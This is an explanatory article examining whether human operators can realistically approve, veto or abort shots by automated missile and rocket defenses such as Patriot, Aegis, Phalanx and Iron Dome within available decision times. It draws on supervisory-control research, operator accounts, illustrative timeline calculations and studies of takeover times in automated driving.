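# Whether human takeover is feasible within missile and rocket defense engagement timelines

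## What does a person do in an automated missile defense?

Missile and rocket defenses are weapons that detect an incoming aircraft, missile or shell by radar and fire at it before it arrives. Patriot, the U.S. Army's main system, launches missiles from the ground against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Aegis does similar work from warships, Iron Dome protects Israeli towns from rockets, and counter-rocket, artillery and mortar defenses (C-RAM) shoot down short-range projectiles in flight. In all of them, computers carry out most of the steps between detection and firing. A person is still responsible for approving, stopping or correcting what the computers do, but it is far from obvious that anyone can do this in the seconds available.

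*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, traces how air defense became automated. Gun crews originally found targets by eye and ear, then fired heavily at whatever threatened them and hoped to hit it. In the 1950s, long-range bombers and costly missiles led commanders to want the best-placed unit to fire one or at most two missiles at each attacker, so somebody had to choose the unit. Computers at first only recommended choices. Patriot, which entered service in the early 1980s, built some of the decision logic into the weapon itself so that its operators could handle more threats and respond faster.

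### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot battery has about 90 soldiers, a radar, several launchers and one truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the cabin seats two to four people and is the only crewed part of the battery. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may fire. The tactical control assistant gives the launch command. A third operator communicates with headquarters and the other batteries.

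An engagement starts when the radar detects an object. Software joins the radar returns into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is going, and then classifies it as an aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile, or missile that homes on radars. A separate step, identification, determines whose object it is. The equipment sends a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer correctly. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, lists what a crew can do when no correct answer comes back: call up the track's flight history on the display, consult outside sources such as radar aircraft, and, for a ballistic missile, look at an ellipse on the screen that marks where it should land.

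This is the first point where a person can change anything, and probably the most valuable. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a decision cycle in which the radar detects and classifies, while people add outside information and context. (Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.) A crew member might know, for instance, that friendly aircraft are due home along this route, or that no other unit has reported a missile launch.

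The next steps are to judge whether the track is hostile and a valid target, and then to decide whether to fire. By Bertuccelli's rough figures, which are only illustrative, the crew has 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the track. The system then assigns a launcher, loads the target data into a missile and launches it. After launch, the interceptor flies itself toward the target, but in Hawley's cycle the operator can still abort while it is in the air.

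The firing method also affects how early the crew must decide. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) lists several methods, including shoot-look-shoot, in which the crew fires, checks the result and fires again if necessary. Because checking takes time, a crew that wants to keep the second shot in reserve has to make its first decision sooner than one that fires a salvo.

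The people in the cabin do not always make the decision to engage. The manual calls the succession of commanders who can authorize an engagement the "kill chain," and directs that authority be delegated to the lowest level possible. But Hawley reports that after Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force took over the authority to engage and still held it when he wrote in 2017, although ballistic missile timelines are often too short to refer the decision to a distant commander. Any such call uses some of the few seconds available to decide.

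### Two modes, two defaults

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Bertuccelli uses the older terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" for these modes. CSIS describes Patriot as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision requiring a human. That description fits semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the launch doesn't require a human either.

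One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping a nuclear missile salvo at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, far more crowded airspace, where classification and identification errors are much more likely. When the Army first fielded it, units were instructed not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because the engagements were too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step.

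The same delay therefore does opposite kinds of damage:

| If nobody decides in time | The track is a real threat | The track is a friendly aircraft or a false target |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No shot, and the threat gets through | No shot, and no harm |
| Automatic mode | The shot goes ahead, as it should | The wrong shot goes ahead |

A slow operator does no harm in two of the four cells, and the mode determines which two. Which mode is better depends on how likely the track is to be a real threat and how much harm each mistake would do. Bertuccelli estimates that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If *M* is the number of deaths from a miss, *W* is the number from a wrong shot and *p* is the probability that the track is a real threat, firing leads to fewer expected deaths when *p* × *M* is greater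 than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*). With *W* at 10 and *M* at 1,000, the threshold is about 1 percent.

By those numbers, a crew should fire at almost anything, which partly explains the appeal of automatic mode. But the numbers apply to a chemical warhead over a town. If a miss and a wrong shot would each kill ten people, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and firing on doubtful tracks by default looks reckless. Bertuccelli himself doubted that such a calculation captured what crews do, because it leaves out fear and time pressure.

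### What counts as a takeover

Takeover means that an operator intervenes in an automated engagement by approving, vetoing or aborting a shot. Each act has a different deadline. The operator must approve a shot while an interceptor can still reach the threat in time, or veto it before the system fires. An abort comes after launch, so it gives the crew extra seconds to correct a wrong shot, at most the length of the interceptor's flight, but it cannot help a crew that failed to fire.

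Changing the mode alters the default for every track that follows. Hawley and colleagues describe a switch from semi-automatic to automatic as "trading control", a phrase from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The computer takes over work from the operator, who can later take it back. Taking it back in the middle of an engagement only makes sense if the operator already has a reason to doubt the track. A veto would then be more direct, so the mode is mainly a decision to make before the raid.

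A person decides whether an object should be shot down and presses a switch or button, but does not steer the interceptor by hand. Ground commands bring Patriot's older PAC-2 missile close to its target, and the missile then homes on radar energy that the ground radar bounces off the target. The newer PAC-3 destroys its target by hitting it, and according to CSIS it carries its own radar seeker and 180 small solid-fuel motors to correct its course in flight. Human reactions are too slow for that steering. If the interceptor and target approach each other at an illustrative 2 kilometers per second, they get 400 meters closer in the fifth of a second a person takes to react.

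### Supervising, and knowing what is going on

Engineers call this work supervisory control, or "on-the-loop" control. A person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. In "in-the-loop" control, by contrast, people make all or most of the decisions themselves. Sheridan developed the idea of supervisory control for spacecraft, because radio signals took too long to arrive for controllers on the ground to fly a distant vehicle moment by moment. He proposed dividing control between them and an onboard computer. Missile defense divides control in much the same way, although the delay comes from the person rather than the signal.

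Sheridan also drew up a ten-step scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action, then proceeds. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond closely to these two levels. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the default from not acting to acting, and Hawley regards the automatic mode as a break with everything before it. That mode gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement logic while it runs.

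A supervisor's work also extends well beyond the engagement. Sheridan lists five functions: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. In an air defense unit, the first two happen hours or days ahead, when staff write the rules of engagement, set identification criteria and define engagement zones. People decide much about a given shot at that stage, but they cannot notice in advance that a particular track is wrong.

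The operator needs situation awareness to do this. Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* gives the standard account, and the definition that followed from it has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. At a Patriot console, perception might be noticing a fast, descending track that has not answered the radio challenge. Understanding would be realizing that the track is on a return route for friendly aircraft and may be one whose radio equipment has failed. Projection would be expecting it, if that guess is right, to turn toward its airfield within half a minute. Someone can have the first level without the other two, and a display full of correct symbols guarantees only the first. Endsley named attention and working memory as the critical limits on how much a person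 can take in and interpret, and adding symbols to the display does not raise those limits.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, reserve the term "positive human control" for cases where the decision to shoot or hold fire rests on conscious problem solving. An operator who simply goes along with the system's recommendation does not meet this standard, even with a finger on the button. This tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias.

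### Bainbridge's argument

The classic reason for doubting that a supervisor can step in when needed comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left handling the awkward and abnormal cases that the designers could not work out how to automate, and watching the machine do the rest.

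Automation then erodes the skills and knowledge the operator would need for those cases. Skills fade without use, and people can quickly recall only the knowledge they use often. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators who run a process by hand also keep a current mental picture of it, made up of conclusions and predictions they have already worked out. Building that picture takes time. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act immediately, without that picture, has only minimal information to work with.

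Watching the machine closely does not solve the problem either. Experiments on vigilance show that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. And if the computer has the job because it decides faster, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Hawley and colleagues, writing about missile crews in 2006, call this the Catch-22 of supervisory control.

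Not all of this carries over to missile defense. Much of Bainbridge's worry about skill concerns manual control, and nobody steers an interceptor by hand. Missile crews may also have information that the computer lacks, in which case they are doing something more useful than repeating its calculation. But the argument about the running picture still applies, and may even be stronger here, because outside information only helps a person who has kept up with that picture. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which restates Bainbridge's argument, adds that monitors without skill would not know what they were looking at, and concludes that they would be useless if they had to take over.

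Bainbridge's remedies depended on how fast a failure develops. If a plant can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, manual shutdown is enough. For somewhat faster failures, responses practiced on a realistic simulator can give the operator more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her simplest case was a process that can shut itself down cheaply. A missile defense has no equivalent, because holding fire, though safe for a friendly pilot, endangers the people under a real missile.

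Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss after the 2003 shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley took the panic to be the crew's scramble to recover situation awareness, and whether the scramble can succeed is a matter of comparing two intervals. Available time runs from the moment a track appears on the operator's display to the last moment at which a decision can change the outcome. Awareness recovery time is what the person needs to understand the situation well enough to judge it. An informed takeover is possible only if

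awareness recovery time + time to decide and act ≤ available time.

Takeover time is the interval between a request to resume control and the operator's first deliberate input. It is usually shorter than awareness recovery time, which is how long the operator needs to understand the situation again. If the available time falls between the two, the operator can press the button before the deadline, but without yet knowing whether that is the right decision.

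## How many seconds does each defense leave for a decision?

Armed forces rarely publish the available time for their missile defenses, but distances and speeds give a fair estimate. Suppose a threat approaches at a steady speed. The radar first detects it at one range, and the interceptor has to hit it at a shorter one. The operator does not get all the seconds in between. The interceptor needs some of them to reach the meeting point, and the equipment needs others to form a track, classify it, display it and, after the decision, carry out the launch. That leaves

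available time = (detection range − intercept range) / threat speed − interceptor flight time − processing time.

If the result is negative, even an instant decision comes too late for an intercept at that range.

### A ship and a low-flying missile

A warship's radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile until the missile comes over the horizon. Radar waves bend slightly around the Earth, so the horizon distance in kilometers is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in meters. For illustration, suppose the radar is at 16 meters and the missile at 5 meters, which puts the horizon about 26 kilometers away. Suppose also that the interceptor is meant to hit the missile 8 kilometers from the ship, that it averages 900 meters per second, and that processing takes 10 seconds. The interceptor then needs about 9 seconds to reach the missile.

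- A missile at 300 meters per second, just below the speed of sound, leaves 60 − 9 − 10, or about 40 seconds.
- A missile at 850 meters per second leaves 21 − 9 − 10, or about 2 seconds.

The second missile is less than three times as fast as the first, but it leaves the operator only about a twentieth as much time to decide, because interceptor flight and processing use up 19 seconds of the available time in both cases. A missile traveling at roughly 950 meters per second would leave the operator no time.

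The ship can gain time by letting the missile come closer. If it accepts an intercept at 2 kilometers, it has about 16 seconds to decide against the fast missile instead of 2, but if the interceptor misses, the missile will hit the ship 2 seconds later. Detecting the missile sooner is a better way to gain time. A radar aircraft that picked it up 100 kilometers away and passed the track to the ship would raise the available time to about 90 seconds. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel 2026), a Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA) report on the war that began with the U.S. and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, recommends sending more such aircraft to the Middle East. They can detect low-flying drones and cruise missiles that ground radars struggle to track.

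Keeping a second shot in reserve shortens the time for a decision. To spend 5 seconds checking the first result and still hit the slower missile at 8 kilometers with another interceptor, the crew must make the first intercept about 12 kilometers out. This cuts the 40 seconds to a little over 20. The ship cannot take such a second shot against the faster missile.

These figures are deadlines for approving a shot. In automatic mode, the operator may have to veto a shot far sooner, because the system can fire as soon as it has a firing solution. Aborting the interceptor in flight gives the operator at most 9 more seconds, the length of that flight.

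### Aegis and its Standard Missiles

An Aegis crew makes many of its decisions in advance by entering rules about speed, altitude, heading and identity that determine which tracks the system may engage. Like Patriot, the ship can then fire its main interceptor, the Standard Missile, either automatically or with a person's approval. A captain who would have only two seconds to decide, as in the example, must choose between these modes before the raid.

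Radar can detect targets at high altitude from much farther away. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) compiled open-source ranges and speeds for a set of threats and radars. They list the Aegis radar's detection range as 310 kilometers. The Chinese DF-17, a hypersonic missile whose speed they put at about 3.4 kilometers per second, would cover that distance in 1.5 minutes. They used this as their "high-stress" case and treated it as a job for full automation, dividing the time evenly among 17 steps from detection to assessment, or about five seconds per step.

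The 1.5 minutes run from detection to impact, but the operator has to decide well before impact. The project lists a speed of 1.2 kilometers per second for the SM-2, an older Standard Missile. At that speed, an intercept 50 kilometers out would take 42 seconds of interceptor flight. With 10 seconds for processing, the operator would have about 24 seconds to decide. This estimate does not address whether an SM-2 could hit such a target. Some of the project's inputs look wrong. For example, it lists a range of 12,000 kilometers for another Chinese missile, the DF-21D, which is several times the usual estimates. That error does not affect the DF-17 case, because there the radar's range limits the time available.

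### Phalanx and the USS Gravely

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radars, used as the last defense of many warships. Sailors switch it on and choose the mode. In automatic mode, it searches for targets, tracks them and fires by itself at those whose speed and course meet its criteria, unless the operator orders it to hold fire. In manual mode, it presents a target and a person has to press the button to fire.

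On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi anti-ship missile over the Red Sea. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* puts the missile within a mile of the ship, and Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) puts it within a nautical mile. Tollast (2024) writes in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* that Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 probably fly at around 1,100 kilometers per hour. At that speed, the missile was five or six seconds from the ship. Officials told CNN that destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, which would have left over 40 seconds at the same speed.

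The official who spoke to Military Times declined to explain why the ship used the gun, so the episode doesn't establish that the crew ran out of time. The radar may have detected the missile late, an interceptor may have missed, or someone may have hesitated. The five or six seconds were what remained after the gun had shot down the missile, so they were not available for a decision.

By a rough calculation, the gun leaves about 11 seconds for a decision against a missile like the one that approached the Gravely, before any allowance for processing. Jones and colleagues list the gun's maximum effective range as about 5.5 kilometers and the speed of its rounds as about 1,100 meters per second. Such a missile takes 13 seconds to fly from 5.5 kilometers to 1.6 kilometers away, and the rounds take at least 1.5 seconds to reach it there. An 850-meter-per-second missile would leave about 3 seconds,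 and processing could easily use up all of that time.

### Patriot against aircraft and against ballistic missiles

Patriot operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage, according to First Lieutenant Justyne Foster, a tactical control officer quoted in *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats* (White), an article by an Air Force public affairs unit. She added that the crew relies heavily on higher headquarters to tell it what is a threat and to keep it from engaging friendly aircraft or false tracks.

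The formula gives a number similar to Foster's. Jones and colleagues list a detection range of 100 kilometers for Patriot, and a range of 20 kilometers and a speed of about 1.4 kilometers per second for the PAC-3 interceptor. With 10 seconds of processing, a ballistic missile traveling at 1.5 kilometers per second leaves about 29 seconds for a decision. The match is partly luck, because a missile traveling at 2 kilometers per second leaves only 16 seconds.

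On the same assumptions, an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second leaves the operator almost five minutes, enough to question it by radio, compare its path with the return routes and call headquarters. An aircraft that appears late from behind a ridge leaves less time. If the software mislabels an aircraft as a missile, the crew acts as if it has only the time a missile would leave, as happened before the mistaken shootdowns of 2003.

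Israeli crews describe the same contrast. In Ynet's *Trigger fingers*, three young officers recount interceptions they ordered. Lieutenant Ron Shavit fired a Patriot at a drone from Gaza in July 2014. He put such decisions at 10 to 45 seconds, and still had time to radio the commander of the air force for permission. Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked, who launched an Arrow interceptor at a missile from Syria in March 2017, consulted nobody, because the missile could have hit before an answer came back. His team was ready 14 seconds after he called it in. Both officers had advance orders on what to shoot at, and Shaked had been at the Arrow battery for only six weeks.

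### Iron Dome

According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, the system engages rockets and shells at ranges of up to 70 kilometers and holds its interceptors back when its computer predicts that a rocket will land in open ground. *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, an article in the trade publication Defense Update, reports that the software calculates more than 800 possible intercepts per target within a few seconds, displays the one it ranks highest and prompts the operator for permission to launch. The interceptor launches immediately after the operator approves. The operator can also choose another plan from the list, or override the system and assign a particular launcher.

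Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, whose crew intercepted rockets fired from Sinai at the town of Eilat in February 2017, described to Ynet a job that involves more than pressing "yes." The radar also picks up birds and clouds, and a real rocket might belong to the fighting inside Sinai rather than threaten Israel. Kisilov had to judge which it was. He had "15 seconds at most," used part of them to ask a technician whose screen showed slightly different data, and gave the order after 14. His account is compatible with the earlier description, since the computer handles the geometry while the officer decides whether the track is what it appears to be. But the article featured only successes, including his, and the retelling may have made the one-second margin seem narrower than it was.

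His 15 seconds are different from the 15 seconds of warning that residents of towns beside the Gaza border get before a rocket lands. An operator defending those towns probably has less time to decide. Suppose a rocket flies for 25 seconds, the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, the interceptor needs 8 to reach the rocket, and the intercept has to happen 5 seconds before impact. The operator then has 7 seconds to decide.

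Rockets fired from farther away should leave more time for a decision. The Times of Israel's *Behind Israel's rocket warnings, an alarmingly complex system* gives the example of a Grad rocket with a range of 40 kilometers, which flies for two minutes. If tracking takes 10 seconds, the interceptor flies for 15, and the intercept comes 10 seconds before impact, 85 seconds are left, far more than Kisilov's 15. The rockets in his case may have had a shorter flight, but crews also have reasons to fire well before the last possible moment. Firing early leaves time for a second shot and may keep debris off the town. The 15 seconds may therefore reflect when crews choose to fire as well as how long the rocket flies, in which case commanders could allow more time, with some loss of protection.

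### Guns on land and launchers on vehicles

The U.S. version of C-RAM mounts the Phalanx gun on a trailer to protect bases. Helicopters and transport aircraft use the same airspace, so the operator contributes mainly by keeping the gun from firing when one is in the way. The operator can do this by withholding approval or ordering the gun to hold fire.

Mortar bombs leave little time for a decision. Jones and colleagues list detection ranges of 10 and 20 kilometers for the Army's two counter-fire radars, but dropped both from their study because the timelines fell well below a minute. In an illustrative case, the radar detects a bomb 5 kilometers away, moving at 200 meters per second, and the gun hits it at 1.5 kilometers. After 5 seconds of processing, about 11 seconds remain. A propeller-driven attack drone moving at 49 meters per second, the study's speed for Iran's Shahed-129, would leave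 more than a minute over the same distance. Cicurel recommends bringing these guns back to defend Gulf bases against drones, which would give their operators much more time than they had against mortars.

Active protection systems for vehicles leave the least time for a decision. Trophy, an Israeli system fitted to tanks, uses small radars on the hull to detect anti-tank rockets and missiles, and destroys them close to the vehicle. A rocket fired from 200 meters away at 250 meters per second arrives in 0.8 seconds. Nobody approves individual shots, and the crew decides only whether to have the system switched on, for instance when friendly infantry are walking beside the tank.

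| Defense and threat | Time to decide | What the operator does | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, subsonic sea-skimming missile | about 40 s | Approves, or stops an automatic shot | Illustrative calculation |
| Aegis, supersonic sea-skimming missile | about 2 s | Same, but in practice sets the mode beforehand | Illustrative calculation |
| Phalanx, subsonic missile | up to 11 s | Sets the mode, can hold fire | Calculation from open-source figures, before processing |
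| Phalanx, supersonic missile | up to 3 s | Sets the mode | Same |
| Patriot, ballistic missile | as little as 30 s | Approves, or stops an automatic shot | Army officer in an official article, who did not specify the threat |
| Patriot, aircraft seen at 100 km | almost 5 min | Identifies, consults, approves | Illustrative calculation |
| Iron Dome, rockets at Eilat | 15 s at most | Judges the track, approves a firing plan | Operator's press interview |
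| Iron Dome, rocket at a border town | about 7 s | Same | Illustrative calculation |
| C-RAM gun, mortar bomb | about 11 s | Checks for friendly aircraft, approves or holds fire | Illustrative calculation |
| Trophy, rocket from 200 m | none | Switches the system on or off | Illustrative calculation |

The time available for a decision depends on both the weapon and the threat, so no system has a single number. A Patriot crew may have minutes to decide on one track and seconds on the next.

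### Flight time, warning time and decision time

The time a crew has to decide differs from both the missile's flight time and the public's warning time, though popular accounts often quote those figures as if the crew had that long. In the Grad example, the rocket flies for 120 seconds. Lieutenant Colonel Levi Itach, then head of the Israeli army's early warning branch, told The Times of Israel that his soldiers hear of a launch after 5 seconds and that residents get 45 seconds to reach shelter. The siren therefore sounds about 75 seconds into the flight. The army delays it deliberately, because tracking the rocket for longer reduces the area that has to take cover, although it also leaves people there less time to do so. Iron Dome's operator decides separately whether to launch an interceptor, and may order the launch before or after the siren.

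Published figures for the Gulf vary even more widely. According to Cicurel, the total flight time of Iranian ballistic missiles is three to ten minutes to Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and twelve to fifteen minutes to Israel. Altman's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (2025) covers the Iranian attack of June 2025 on Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. In it, General Dan Caine, chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, tells reporters that the Patriot crew knew it would have about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail." Those 120 seconds had to cover both the decision and the interceptors' flight, while Foster's 30 seconds cover only the decision. All three figures can be true of the same attack, but treating a ten-minute flight as decision time would overstate the time to decide twentyfold. The National's headline *One minute to impact* (2026), about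 Kuwait, is hard to interpret without knowing which interval the minute measures.

Early warning tells a crew what to expect, but it does not add to the available time, which starts when the track appears. At Al Udeid the crew had heard for hours that an attack was likely and had orders to point its launchers north. In 2026 Iran attacked the sources of such warnings, hitting a long-range radar at Al Udeid and a missile defense radar in Jordan. Cicurel notes that later detection leaves less time to respond. If a defense depends on the damaged radar for its track, the formula shows that it loses nearly 7 seconds for every 10 kilometers of lost detection range against a missile traveling at 1.5 kilometers per second.

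### How solid the numbers are

Official figures are few and imprecise. Caine and Foster were in a position to know, but Caine gave the two-minute figure while telling reporters a story, and Foster gave the 30-second figure for a public affairs article. Neither specified the type of missile or when the count starts. The Israeli officers spoke from experience about single events. The flight times to the Gulf are a think tank's estimates, and the estimate of 10 to 60 seconds for a Patriot crew comes from Bertuccelli, who was a student at the time.

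The calculations here are order-of-magnitude estimates, because each radar's detection range against a given target, the software's processing time, the interceptor's speed, and the rules a crew has loaded are classified. The estimates can distinguish a defense that leaves a minute for a decision from one that leaves two seconds, but not 15 seconds from 25.

### What a salvo does to the time per target

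All of these figures assume one threat at a time. Suppose instead that several tracks appear *s* seconds apart, that each allows *T* seconds, and that one operator has to judge all *n* of them in turn. The operator can then spend at most

*s* + (*T* − *s*) / *n*

seconds on each. If the tracks all appear at once, *s* is zero and the limit is simply *T* / *n*.

Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid. With Foster's 30 seconds, a single crew facing all of them at once would have had about 2 seconds per missile. Two U.S. batteries were on the base, so an even split would have given each crew about 4 seconds per missile. Caine said that Qatari crews also fired. If the missiles had come 5 seconds apart, a single crew would have had nearly 7 seconds for each. *Shielded by Fire*, an earlier JINSA report (Cicurel, 2025), counts about 30 Patriot interceptors launched and 13 missiles stopped. The attack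 was small for that war, and Iran had announced it in advance.

The attacks on Israel were larger. Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles in the 12 days of June 2025, by the same report's count, and the worst rounds involved up to 200, according to The Jerusalem Post. If 20 crews had split 200 simultaneous missiles evenly, each crew would have had ten, or 3 seconds per missile. Software reduces the load by setting aside missiles that will fall in open country. Israel and the United States tried to intercept only 322 of the 532 missiles that threatened Israeli territory. But an operator with 3 seconds per missile can hardly check which ones the software has set aside.

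The 2026 war began on a larger scale and over a wider area. Cicurel reports that Iran launched more than 430 ballistic missiles at targets in several countries on the first day. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 137 of them, along with 209 drones, according to defense ministry figures in Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Missiles come in bunches, so crews cannot give each one the attention they could if those 346 objects had arrived evenly over 24 hours, about four minutes apart. *Patterns of Iranian Attacks Against Israel in Operation "Roar of the Lion"* (2026), from the Israeli research center Alma, records 44 waves against Israel on the first day and 55 on the second. The Jerusalem Post estimated that each salvo on the first day contained a dozen to two dozen missiles. Only estimates are available because Israeli military censorship forbids publishing the number of missiles in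 a barrage, Ynet notes. If 24 missiles arrived at once and a single crew had 30 seconds to respond, it would have little more than one second for each.

In practice, crews judge tracks as a group. Kisilov saw four rockets, recognized a barrage and made one decision for all of them. This leaves all the available time for a single judgment, and it works well if everything in the group is a rocket. But if the display shows a friendly aircraft or a false track among the rockets, the crew approves it along with the rest.

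By the second week of the 2026 war, Iran was firing fewer than 30 ballistic missiles a day across the region. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* (2026) reports that the Army command responsible for air defense in the Middle East shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months, or about three a day. A crew that faces two or three missiles after hours or days of waiting has nearly all of the available time to decide on each.

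The shortage of interceptors, however, gives crews more reason to choose shoot-look-shoot, which requires an earlier first decision. David Shank, a former head of the Army's air defense school, told Altman that the Al Udeid crews probably fired two to four interceptors at each missile. Firing in pairs spares the crew a second decision but uses more interceptors. The U.S. stock of Patriot interceptors fell from 2,330 before the war to about 800 by late July 2026, according to a CSIS estimate that Aviation Week cites.

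## How long do people need to regain awareness after automation hands over?

Most measurements of how long people take to regain awareness come from driving experiments. Researchers have run well over a hundred, mostly since 2015, in which a car drives itself while the person behind the wheel reads, plays a game or watches a film, and then signals that person to take over. Engineers call this conditionally automated driving. The signal, usually a beep together with a light or a vibration, is called a takeover request. The notice is the time between the request and the point where the car can no longer drive itself, such as at a blocked lane. The results may not hold for trained crews at weapons consoles.

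Studies have produced hundreds of figures for how fast drivers act after automation hands over, but only a handful for how fast they understand the situation, because understanding is much harder to measure. Sensors record the moment when a driver steers or brakes, but researchers have to infer understanding from what drivers remember or where they look, and most experiments don't measure it.

### The first response

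Researchers disagree about which input marks the end of the takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found two conventions. Some researchers measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel or press a button. Others measure until the driver makes a conscious movement, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way down. The review uses the second convention because the time it takes to get hands to the wheel hardly varies with the situation and is probably largely reflex. Under either convention, the measured time can end before the driver knows what is happening, since even a deliberate 2-degree turn can be in the wrong direction.

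The review draws many of its numbers from an earlier meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times under different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of that spread reflects what the researchers asked people to do. In one study, participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest study, participants had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds on average.

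Most people take over within a few seconds, but some take far longer, so a system designed for the average driver gives slower ones too little time. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread of takeover times rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the typical driver usually also widen the gap between typical and slow drivers. The published averages also omit the people who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that any participant who did not respond before the simulated crash had no takeover time to record and was left out of the mean, which biases it.

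Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and times from real cars can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The risk of a real crash may make people quicker, but the gap may have as much to do with attention as with the realism of the simulators. Manufacturers usually pay their test drivers to watch the road, whereas participants were busy with another task in 377 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected.

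Most experiments stage an emergency, but Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested drivers without one for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They had 26 people travel at 70 miles per hour on a simulated motorway, and the car asked them to take over at random intervals. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, and those who had been doing another task took longer. Stanton argued that designers should allow for the whole range, not just the mean or median.

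### Faster under pressure, and worse

The driver who took 25.7 seconds could almost certainly have acted sooner. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors, adjusts the seat and then takes the wheel, while a driver who is about to hit something skips the preliminaries. Takeover times averaged 3.95 seconds in unhurried situations and 3.03 seconds in moderately urgent ones. In urgent situations they averaged 2.25 seconds. (Zhang and colleagues counted a situation as urgent if a collision was at most 8 seconds away, or if participants had instructions to react as fast as possible.)

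Such averages mix experiments that differ in many ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long notice instead of short | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
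| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers responded one second faster after a single earlier takeover, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. Many of the recorded responses therefore come from drivers who had recently practiced and knew that a request was coming. A driver caught by surprise would probably be slower than the recorded times.

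Drivers who get less warning respond faster, partly by looking less before they act. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013) in which the car was heading for a stationary obstacle. On average, drivers looked up from their other task after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. Their first real steering or braking came after 2.1 seconds when they had 5 seconds of warning, and after 2.9 seconds when they had 7. The typical driver with 5 seconds of warning had therefore started to maneuver before checking what was behind or alongside. Drivers in that group also braked and steered more abruptly.

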